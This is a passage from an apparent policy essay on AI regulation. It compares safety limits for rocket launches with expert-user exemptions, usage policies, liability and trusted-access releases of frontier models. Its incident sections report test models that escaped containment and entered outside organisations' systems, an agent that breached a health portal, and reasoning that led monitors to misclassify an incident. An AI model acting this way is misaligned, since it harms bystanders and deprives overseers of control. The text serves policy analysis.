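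Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. Punishing operators may encourage others to pay attention, but people are bad at watching for a rare failure hour after hour. A company that runs such tests can know this in advance.

After the crash, Uber made its cars less dependent on the operator's attention. It removed the one-second delay, left the cars' original emergency braking on, and put a second person back in each car. A limit on the risk to pedestrians would have pushed Uber to make these changes earlier, because the company would have had to estimate how often real operators look away.

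### AI tests that reached outside systems

AI companies apply something close to an expert-user exemption in their own tests. Because only specialists run the tests, companies often switch off the safeguards that block dangerous requests in the released product. They need to know what a model can do without those safeguards. But as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges, switching them off is safe only if the test environment keeps the model contained.

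In 2026 several test environments failed to contain the models being tested. OpenAI disclosed in July that some of its models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents in which its models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

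Few people know more about these models than the staff who test them, but their knowledge didn't protect anyone in these four incidents. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, and no one at Anthropic or its testing partner stepped in. Anthropic found the first three incidents in July, when it reviewed about 141,000 test runs. It did not find the fourth, which dated from January, until August. OpenAI may have had a similar problem. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI didn't notice the Hugging Face intrusion until well after it was contained.

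Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. By September, after a fuller analysis, it judged the models' behaviour misaligned. The models had tended to dismiss evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no sign that they had tried to hide their actions or had any goal beyond the exercise.

When Anthropic recreated one of the incidents in a simulation, the model from the original incident took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two later models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these results because the later models took the action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. A new rocket fails on its early flights about as often as those later models did, but its operator has to plan for the failure. A similar rule for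 AI would require a company to assume that the model will misbehave and show that it couldn't do much damage outside the test.

Anthropic now has monitors that can block dangerous actions while a test is running. In the company's checks, they reliably caught the behaviour seen in these incidents. Separate monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed one incident because the reasoning led them to classify it as not real.

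Isolation can't solve the whole problem, since some tests need a live connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had deliberately given a model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

### The Medicare breach

An AI agent can also enter an outside system while doing ordinary work. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed public and non-public files on the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website for data from Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was working on a health research task, according to *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (Health Tech World, 2026). *Breached!* (Hollingworth, 2026) adds that three other government systems may have been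 compromised.

The Australian public learned about the breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI agents also took over a German wiki, which the company confirmed only after Reuters had reported it (Nolan, 2026). A launch operator, by contrast, has to tell the public beforehand where debris from a normal flight is likely to land. AI companies can't announce an accident in advance, but they can tell the people affected as soon as they find out.

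None of the reports cited here mentions a physical injury, so a limit that counted only casualties would not have covered any of these incidents. The FAA's launch rule has a separate limit for property that matters to the whole country, such as military or space infrastructure. The chance of disabling any such asset generally can't exceed 1 in 1,000. A limit for AI would need a similar provision for private records and for services such as hospitals and power grids.

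### Military targeting in Iran

Civilians in a war zone are bystanders to the systems armies use to choose targets. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a Newsweek report from November 2026, describes the use of Maven, an AI-enabled system from the American company Palantir, in the US-Israeli war on Iran. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

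Press reports that cite US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

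The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so the public record doesn't show whether the software suggested the school as a target or what the person who approved the strike saw. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams can work at once, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent checking a particular target.

If outdated intelligence was the cause, a trained operator would have been a weak safeguard. Someone who checks a suggested target against the same outdated records will probably approve it, however careful they are. The check protects civilians only if the operator has newer or independent information and enough time to use it.

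The law of war already protects civilians regardless of the attacker's tools or training. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. Neither duty sets a numerical limit, so an outsider can't calculate beforehand whether an AI-supported campaign will comply, whereas the FAA can do so for a rocket launch.

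### Models that stay inside the company

The FAA's limits on risk to the public apply to a licensed launch whether the rocket is new or has flown many times. AI law has mostly applied once a company offers a model to customers, so it has had less effect on models that only the developer's staff use. These models can be more capable than the ones on sale, and they might harm bystanders even though their users are about as expert as users can be.

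California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is one of the few laws that deal directly with developers' internal use of their own models. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the state summaries of their assessments of internal use, normally every three months. The plan must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

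Under SB 53, each company chooses and publishes its own risk thresholds and has to follow them. The law sets no maximum risk. It also concerns only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Its computing-power threshold could exclude a model that is just as dangerous but was trained more efficiently.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but most of the incidents that count involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. A model deceiving its developer to escape control also counts, if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic's four incidents, as the company describes them, probably fit none of these definitions. Companies also don't have to count the federal government's lawful activities as a catastrophic risk, which excludes most military use.

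The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers who place general-purpose models on the EU market. It excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions, and it's doubtful that an accidental escape from a simulation counts as such a test. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, fills part of this gap. Companies that sign it agree to assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to report serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show another way that they comply with the AI Act. A developer that built a model only for its own research and never offered it in Europe might have no duties under the code or the Act.

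Older laws still apply to the damage. Breaking into a computer is a crime in most countries, but the offence usually requires intent, and nobody at Anthropic meant its models to enter real systems. A victim could instead sue the company for negligence, but would first have to know about the intrusion. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed the intrusion.

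## Keeping a professional tool with trained people

The staff who test an unreleased model work for the company that built it, but a tool for professionals goes to people the developer has never met. A lighter safety standard for the tool makes sense only as long as those people are trained.

Even a little use by untrained people can let many more mistakes through. In the invented example, doctors catch 90% of a model's mistakes and people at home catch 20%. If one in seven uses of the doctors' version came from someone at home, twice as many mistakes would get through as with doctors alone. With the catch rates of the most and least experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment (45.5% and 19.8%), the same mix would let through only about 7% more. Keeping outsiders away therefore matters most when experts are much better than everyone else at catching mistakes, which is also when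 they have the best claim to an exemption.

Rules try to keep a tool with trained people in several ways.

| Method | What it checks | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or credential check | That the account holder has a profession's training | Someone else uses the account, or the training doesn't cover the task |
| Duty on the organisation using the tool | That the organisation chose competent people and gave them authority | The people are competent but have no time, and nobody outside looks until something goes wrong |
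| Contract terms | Usually nothing in advance | Users don't read the terms, and the developer can't see whether they follow them |

A licence is hard to fake, and the body that issued it can revoke it. But it covers a whole profession, so a dermatologist's licence also gives access to answers about heart drugs. A check at sign-up identifies the account holder, but the person typing six months later could be a receptionist at a shared computer. It would help if hospitals issued the accounts and closed them when employees left.

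Account checks cannot stop a doctor from pasting an answer into a message to a patient without reading it. The tool's output then reaches a consumer, even though only a licensed professional logged in.

### Competence and oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act relies mainly on duties for organisations. Its definition of a deployer, which the German engineering association VDE quotes, covers any organisation or person that uses an AI system, except someone using it for a personal, non-professional activity. The Act's competence duties therefore don't apply to a parent looking up a dose at home, who isn't a deployer as a hospital is.

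The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) softened one of these duties and postponed the others.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Developers and deployers of any AI system | Support their staff's understanding of AI | Since February 2025, in its softer form since July 27, 2026 |
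| Article 9(5) | Developers of high-risk systems | Consider the deployer's expected training when reducing risks | From December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 |
| Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can oversee it | The same dates |
| Article 26(2) | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give the oversight to competent people | The same dates |

The December 2027 date is for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. The August 2028 date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Before the amendment, all the Act's rules were due to apply by August 2027. A high-risk system on the market before its date is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

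Article 4 used to oblige organisations to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Organisations now have to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they needn't guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. EU lawmakers gave the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change. *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says the article requires no certificate, standard course or regular inspection in advance. The regulator warns, however, that a lack of literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if someone is harmed, so it recommends keeping records of training. An employer who does very little may therefore face no challenge until after an accident.

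The duties for high-risk systems are stricter and begin with the developer. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers first to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks that remain, and provide deployers with information and, where appropriate, training. In doing so, they must give "due consideration" to the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer.

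That clause doesn't exempt systems built for expert users. The same article requires developers to test every high-risk system before release, against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance, so the developer of a program that reads scans must test it even if its customers are radiologists. Developers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups, who often aren't its users.

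The users' training could still make some difference, because the Act requires the remaining risk to be "acceptable" without giving a number. A developer might argue that a risk is acceptable because radiologists will catch most of the errors. The mammography experiment is a good reason for regulators to ask for evidence that they will.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires an AI system to be designed so that its human overseers can understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias. This last requirement is weak, because general warnings about AI errors have had little effect on how much people rely on AI. Being able to reverse an output helps more, but only when the overseer already suspects a mistake.

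The article sets its strictest requirement for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The most experienced radiologists caught 45.5% of false suggestions. If two checkers each caught that share of false matches and missed errors independently, together they would catch about 70% (1 − 0.545²). Two people looking at the same pair of similar faces will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the second check for police, border and asylum authorities if they consider it disproportionate, though a false match in those settings could lead to someone losing their freedom.

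The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers the matching duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the developer's instructions and monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must stop using it and report the problem.

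The wording covers more than a licence check. Authority means that a nurse who spots a bad recommendation can overrule it, and support could reasonably include enough time to read it. But the article sets no exam or minimum time per case, and it lets deployers organise their own staff. A clinic with too few doctors could assign 200 cases a day to one well-qualified overseer, and an inspector would have to look at the rota to see the problem.

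The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26 or of the passages in Article 9 on training and testing. But it lets the European Commission limit some duties for AI in regulated products where the product's own safety law protects people at least as well. That power covers Articles 9 and 14 but not Article 26, so a device exempted from some testing rules will still need a competent overseer.

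### What OpenAI and Anthropic require of professional users

AI companies in Europe and elsewhere also use their terms to require a professional's involvement. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since November 20, apply the same rules to all its products, both consumer and professional. They prohibit building or offering tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional".

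The wording was broader a year earlier, in October 2025, when OpenAI prohibited the "provision" of such advice. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* reported that many users concluded ChatGPT would stop answering medical and legal questions, but it kept answering them. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, a summary by the law firm Baker Donelson, explained that people could still ask for advice and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. The present wording is clearer because it restricts people who build tools for others, not people who ask ChatGPT about their own symptoms.

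This is a little awkward for OpenAI, because a start-up that uses OpenAI's models to give the public tailored medical advice needs a licensed professional, while ChatGPT answers the public's health questions without one. OpenAI's disclaimer about diagnosis and treatment describes what ChatGPT is for, but people use ChatGPT and the start-up's product in much the same way.

OpenAI also prohibits automating high-stakes actions in medicine, law, employment and similar areas without human review. The policy doesn't require the reviewer to be qualified.

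Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" 11 kinds of AI recommendation, including medical, legal, financial, hiring and housing ones. This person must review the recommendation, and be able to change it, before it reaches someone who might rely on it or becomes a decision about them. The reviewer needs the training or experience to judge the output, but needs a licence only where the law requires one for the work. The person affected must also be told clearly that AI was involved.

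Anthropic's *Usage policy update*, from 2025, applied its requirements for high-risk uses only to consumer-facing output, not to dealings between businesses. The current policy applies them to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, so a bank that uses it to reject mortgage applications needs a reviewer even if no customer sees the software. The only extra duty for consumer-facing chatbots is to disclose that they are AI.

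The policy's requirements depend more on who could be harmed than on who is using Claude. Lawyers can use Claude for internal drafts without a formal review, because the review happens later, before the advice reaches the client. Where the law allows, an insurer can pay a claim on Claude's recommendation without a human check, but it can't reject one that way. The policy is harder to apply when someone asks Claude about their own test results, because no one else checks the answer before they rely on it.

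Anthropic requires that a qualified person be able to stop machinery such as a robot arm or a drug pump at any time. The equipment must also limit force or dose independently of the model. This is safer than relying on the operator alone, because a nurse will probably notice a tenfold overdose but could miss it.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI can easily see whether customers comply. Anthropic says it monitors for violations and may suspend accounts, but a law firm's traffic looks the same whether or not a lawyer reads each letter before it goes out. Both companies also try to control who gets access. Anthropic prohibits false professional credentials and unauthorised resale, and OpenAI must approve services that pass on direct access to its models. They vet more strictly for access to their most dangerous capabilities.

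Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes another use of the terms, with AI companies disclaiming legal advice to shift liability to users. EU law also gives such terms some weight. Under the AI Act, a business that turns a general AI system into a high-risk one takes over the original developer's duties. The developer normally has to help with documents and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

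### AI therapy in Illinois

Illinois set a similar legal boundary in 2025. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $10,000.

Licensed therapists may use AI for support if they take full responsibility for it. They may use it to schedule appointments, prepare notes and look for trends in anonymised data. It may also draft a treatment plan if the therapist reviews and approves it. Therapists may not let AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent decisions about therapy or detect emotions.

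This is much stricter than an expert-user exemption, because even an expert can't use the AI for the main task. Whether a use is legal also doesn't depend on how well the AI performs. A chatbot that matched good therapists in trials would still be illegal as a therapist, while a note-taking program that regularly misstated what clients had said would be legal. Clients would rely on the therapist to catch those errors when reading the notes.

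The boundary also depends partly on labels. The Act exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". A general chatbot that comforts someone but never uses the word "therapy" might fit that exemption. But the Act defines therapy to include services that improve a person's mental health, which could cover the same conversation. Courts may have to decide which reading applies. Until they do, a company has an obvious reason to describe its product as wellness support.

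### The Titan's "mission specialists"

The American company OceanGate shows how far a business can take relabelling. It sold trips to the wreck of the Titanic in a submersible called Titan, which imploded in June 2023, killing all five people on board. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) announced the investigation's results and 17 safety recommendations.

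OceanGate called its paying passengers "mission specialists". According to Salina Post (2025), investigators found that the company did this to get around the rules for small passenger vessels and to present its submersibles as research vessels. Former mission specialists and employees told them that people had joined "purely for a ride in the submersible, not for scientific research". The company and its chief executive, Stockton Rush, had received many warnings that the classification was fraudulent.

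gCaptain reports that the primary cause of the vessel's loss was the structural failure of its carbon-fibre hull, and that the company had exploited gaps and confusion in the rules to operate outside established deep-sea practice. According to Marine Technology News, the Coast Guard report also lists the misrepresentation of passengers and the lack of formal training or credentials for pilots as contributing factors. Passenger rules would at least have given the authorities a reason to inspect the vessel.

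Consent couldn't justify the lighter treatment either, because the mission specialists knew in a general way that the dive was dangerous, but not how dangerous this vessel was. 6abc's *Titan submersible implosion final report critical of CEO's inadequate oversight* quotes the investigators' finding that Rush had falsely claimed large safety margins and misled the specialists about testing.

Even real oceanographers would have died in that hull, because a passenger's knowledge could not keep the water out. So an exemption needs both proof that users are trained and a reason why their training would reduce the particular danger. A title that the company itself hands out shouldn't count as proof. US rules for private spaceflight are better here because they require real training for the crew. For AI, the closest equivalent to a mission specialist is a user who ticks a box marked "I am a health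 professional". A regulator could test that label by looking at what those users do, for example whether they mostly ask about patients or about themselves.

### Liability for foreseeable users

Product liability law avoids some of these problems because it takes into account a product's likely users as well as its intended ones. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It counts software as a product, and according to DataGuidance's *EU*, the directive's recitals treat AI developers as manufacturers.

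Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider all the circumstances, including the labelling, the needs of the intended users and any "reasonably foreseeable use". The EU's 1985 directive, whose wording Lexploria reproduces, already excluded misuse only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances.

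Suppose a company sells a dosing tool for pharmacists, and parents can get in by ticking a box. A parent follows a wrong answer, and the child is badly hurt. The company could argue that it designed and labelled the tool for pharmacists, and a court would consider this. But if parents were likely to find the tool and the box was the only obstacle, their use was foreseeable. The court could then find that the tool should have been safe enough for them. A proper licence check would strengthen the company's defence.

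Several other provisions weaken the defence that the user was a trained professional, or should have been:

- A contract can't limit or exclude the company's liability to the injured person, so "for professionals only" in the terms isn't enough.
- If a defect and another person's mistake together cause the harm, the company still owes the victim full compensation. It can't pay a patient less because the doctor should have caught the error.
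- A court must presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, a system that its users can't properly oversee could fall under this.
- A court must also presume a defect or its causal role if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim shows that it is likely.

The company can try to rebut either presumption. It may also owe less if the victim was at fault, which could apply to an adult who lied about having a licence and was then hurt by the tool. In the dosing case the victim is the child, so the parent's carelessness probably wouldn't reduce the child's compensation.

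The EU rule on doctors' mistakes differs from the US learned intermediary doctrine, under which an adequate warning to the doctor can satisfy the manufacturer's duty to warn. In the EU, the instructions given to the doctor help a court decide whether the product was defective, but once the court finds a defect, the doctor's failure does not excuse the manufacturer.

Liability has limits as a safeguard. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property or data. Someone who lost only money in a lawsuit after bad legal advice from an AI would need to rely on other laws. One wrong answer may not prove a defect, since even a good model makes occasional mistakes. Compensation also comes after the injury, although the prospect of paying it gives a developer reason to find out who is actually using a professional tool.

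### Competent people without credentials

A developer that fears such claims will be tempted to check credentials very strictly, but strict checks can exclude competent users. ChatGPT for Clinicians is open to four licensed US professions. That leaves out medical students, retired doctors and doctors licensed abroad, and would also leave out clinical officers like those in the Nairobi trial. Some of these people may catch more errors than a licensed doctor who hasn't seen a similar case for 20 years.

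How much people lose when they can't use a professional tool depends on what they can use instead. A retired doctor who can't get the clinicians' version can still ask ordinary ChatGPT, which runs on similar models, so the loss is fairly small. It is larger if the professional version has abilities that the public one lacks. Illinois's law could cause an even greater loss, because a person who can't afford a therapist may have no good substitute for the chatbot.

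Anthropic's definition of a qualified person accepts experience in place of a licence unless the law requires one, so people like these can meet it more easily. But experience is hard to verify remotely, and a dishonest user can claim it as easily as OceanGate's passengers could claim to be specialists.

A developer could instead test the skill that the exemption depends on. It could show applicants 20 answers with planted mistakes, mixed in with correct ones, and admit those who catch at least 18. Someone who normally catches 20% of mistakes would have almost no chance of passing. The test would be much worse at separating good users from very good ones. Someone who normally catches 80% would pass about 21% of the time, and someone who normally catches 90% would fail about 32% of the time. A test with 100 planted mistakes would be fairer, but few busy nurses would complete it. The test would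 also have to penalise rejecting correct answers, or applicants could pass by rejecting everything.

People also check more carefully when they know they are taking a test, so their results would overstate how many errors they normally catch. Planting a few mistakes in routine work would give a better estimate, as long as the software revealed each one before it could affect a patient.

How strictly a developer should screen users depends on who would be harmed by wrongly admitting someone. If an adult will use a medical tool only on himself, he bears most of the risk, and a brief test with a clear warning may be enough. If he will be advising patients, the risk falls on them, and a stricter test that turns away a few competent applicants is easier to defend.

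## Releasing frontier models to vetted users first

Admitting the wrong person does the most harm when the tool can hurt many people unconnected to the user. Some frontier models can break into computers or help with dangerous biology, and their developers now often give only vetted users access to these abilities. Such a programme, known as trusted access, can be a step towards public release or a lasting division between two groups of users.

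OpenAI made staged release well known in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs. The company worried that people would use it for spam and fake news, so in February it published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the largest in November. In the meantime, a few research groups studied the bigger versions, and OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then the delay had become much less useful, because two recent graduates had published their own replica of the largest version in August.

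In 2020 OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved customers send requests to it. A developer that does this can cut off a user later, which it can't do once it has published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall published weights and that users can get round the safeguards built into them. Limiting who may download the weights is also unreliable. In 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum.

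### One model in two forms

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it didn't plan to sell to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could repair such flaws. Tolomia's *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (2026) reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time of the expansion in June.

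On June 9 Anthropic released a newer model in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, separate AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5. If one detects a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

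This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Most people never ask about malicious software, so the restriction probably affects mainly users such as security analysts, who may ask about little else.

Mythos 5 has the same abilities as Fable 5 but answers the cyber requests itself. Its vetted users therefore get the same product with fewer blocks, whereas doctors may get one with less proof of reliability under the FDA's exemption.

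Anthropic also planned a programme for biologists that would lift the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep the cyber ones, since a gene-therapy researcher doesn't need a model that can attack computer networks. Lifting only the safeguards that get in the way of a person's work limits the damage if that person is dishonest or loses control of their account.

Biologists had good reason to want such a programme, because Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model. Earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it went further because it was concerned about well-resourced malicious groups and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models beat specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus that doctors use to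 deliver gene therapies. That skill is useful in medicine but might also help someone design a dangerous virus, and a classifier can't easily separate questions with a medical purpose from those with a harmful one.

Anthropic has since loosened the public restrictions. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September version can look for software flaws but not write code that exploits them. Harmless questions about medicine and basic biology now set off the safeguards 85% less often than at the June launch.

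The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9 and again share one underlying model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that for most uses, flagged cyber requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. Organisations can apply for Mythos through separate verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

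### What the vetting checks

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access, which the company introduced in October. A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Authorised test attacks and the tools for them | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
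| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Evidence about the work | A description of it | Certifications, accreditation or a record of past work, for example | Authority to test such systems, and a need that Red Team Access can't meet |
| Evidence of accountability | Identity check and secure accounts | Also background checks and devices the organisation controls | Also a review with the US government |
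| Number of users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |

The requirements get stricter as the users get more skilled. This is the opposite of an ordinary exemption for expert users, because the concern here is misuse rather than mistakes. Anthropic therefore wants the most evidence of supervision from the teams that are best at attacking computers.

An independent researcher may be a better hacker than anyone at a large bank but can apply only for Defense Access. The bank can check its employees' backgrounds, control their devices, and confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test in advance. A person working alone can't easily offer the same assurances.

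Even the lowest level of access greatly expands who can use these models. In April, about 50 organisations could use a Mythos-class model. Six months later, individuals could apply for access with an identity document and a description of their security work, although many of their more dangerous requests are still blocked.

Google and OpenAI also consider more than users' skill. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* describes a scheme for defenders in which Google checks an organisation's security history and ethical record. Approved organisations may give access only to their own security teams, must track how those teams use it, and can't resell it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* accepts only selected institutions with OpenAI service agreements, and the company considers their biosafety and security controls.

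These checks are aimed at people who would pass a test of skill. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. The scientists' training didn't protect other people from that risk, whatever the scientists intended.

If a vetted tester misuses Mythos, most victims will probably be bystanders, such as a bank's customers, and the tester's skill doesn't make the risk to them more acceptable.

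### Help for novices and help for experts

In developers' safety frameworks, expertise can increase the danger. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" biological capability if it gives meaningful help to novices (people with a basic technical background) in creating a known threat. A model can count as "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly distinguished between helping people with basic technical training and helping state programmes that already have expert teams.

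Novices matter because there are so many of them. Suppose 1,000 people want to cause a disaster but lack the skill, and a model raises each one's chance of success from zero to 1 in 1,000. The model then adds one expected disaster. Now suppose only ten experts have the same aim, and the model raises each one's chance from 10% to 20%. This also adds one expected disaster, but experts may be able to cause a much worse one. (All of these numbers are invented.)

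Vetting works well against the novices, since few of them could produce a security certification or an institution's biosafety records. The experts could produce both, so trusted access depends on background checks, supervision and monitoring to guard against them.

OpenAI's framework handles cybersecurity differently, basing its threshold mainly on the kinds of attack a model could automate. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February, was the first model OpenAI classed as highly capable in this area.

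Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran an exercise with PhD-level biologists to see whether the model could match human specialists. It concluded that the model was still below the next risk tier and kept Mythos 5's restrictions on biology research. A model that did reach that tier would weaken the case for trusted access in biology, because the vetted scientists would be the people it could help do the most damage.

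### Limited releases by OpenAI and Google

OpenAI runs a two-level system much like Anthropic's. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes a less restricted version of GPT-5.5 that vetted defenders use to look for bugs and study malware.

In June, OpenAI restricted access to an entire model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026), it did so at the US government's request, releasing the model first to about 20 government-approved customers. OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model didn't cross the company's own risk threshold. But it acknowledged that Sol might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools. OpenAI expected to widen access within weeks and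 objected to this kind of government approval becoming the long-term default.

The government had already used export controls against Anthropic. On June 12, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, it barred foreign nationals from both models. It did so after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time.

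Nationality is a poor guide to skill or intent. The order would have excluded a British hospital's security chief, for example, but not an American criminal.

On June 26 the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 restricted. Fortune (2026) took the continued restriction as a sign that officials were wary of wide access even with Anthropic's added limits. For a few days, those organisations could use Mythos 5 while nobody could use Fable 5, which had more safeguards. That makes sense only if the government trusted the vetted customers more than the safeguards.

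The controls ended on June 30, after Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Google's restriction of Gemini 4 Argon was much shorter. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that on September 30 the company withheld the model from the public for the time being. Schenck's *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) adds that the first testers were a very limited group concerned with cyber defence. On October 13, Kavukcuoglu announced in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) that the model was available to everyone.

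The public waited nearly nine months for the largest GPT-2 model, nine weeks between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, and 13 days for Argon. A short delay gives some defenders a head start, but the division between Fable and Mythos has no end date, so how Anthropic decides who qualifies for Mythos matters much more.

### A head start for defenders

The main argument for early access is that defenders can repair software before attackers have an equally good model. Looking first helps defenders a great deal if attackers would find the same flaws. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, calls the interval before attackers catch up an "adaptation window". Google's Fairwind programme, which gives priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software, began in September with more than 650 partners.

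Early access can also protect people who never get it. If Linux developers fix a flaw that Mythos found, a small clinic that runs Linux gets the update too. Hansson's test of fairness requires this kind of shared benefit.

But the benefit depends on repairs, and the figure of 10,000 flaws counts only discoveries. Someone has to write and test each fix, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* reports that in Anthropic's testing, Mythos wrote an exploit for an already public Windows flaw in 31 minutes. A hospital that takes a month to install updates would be exposed for almost the whole month if attackers had a model that fast.

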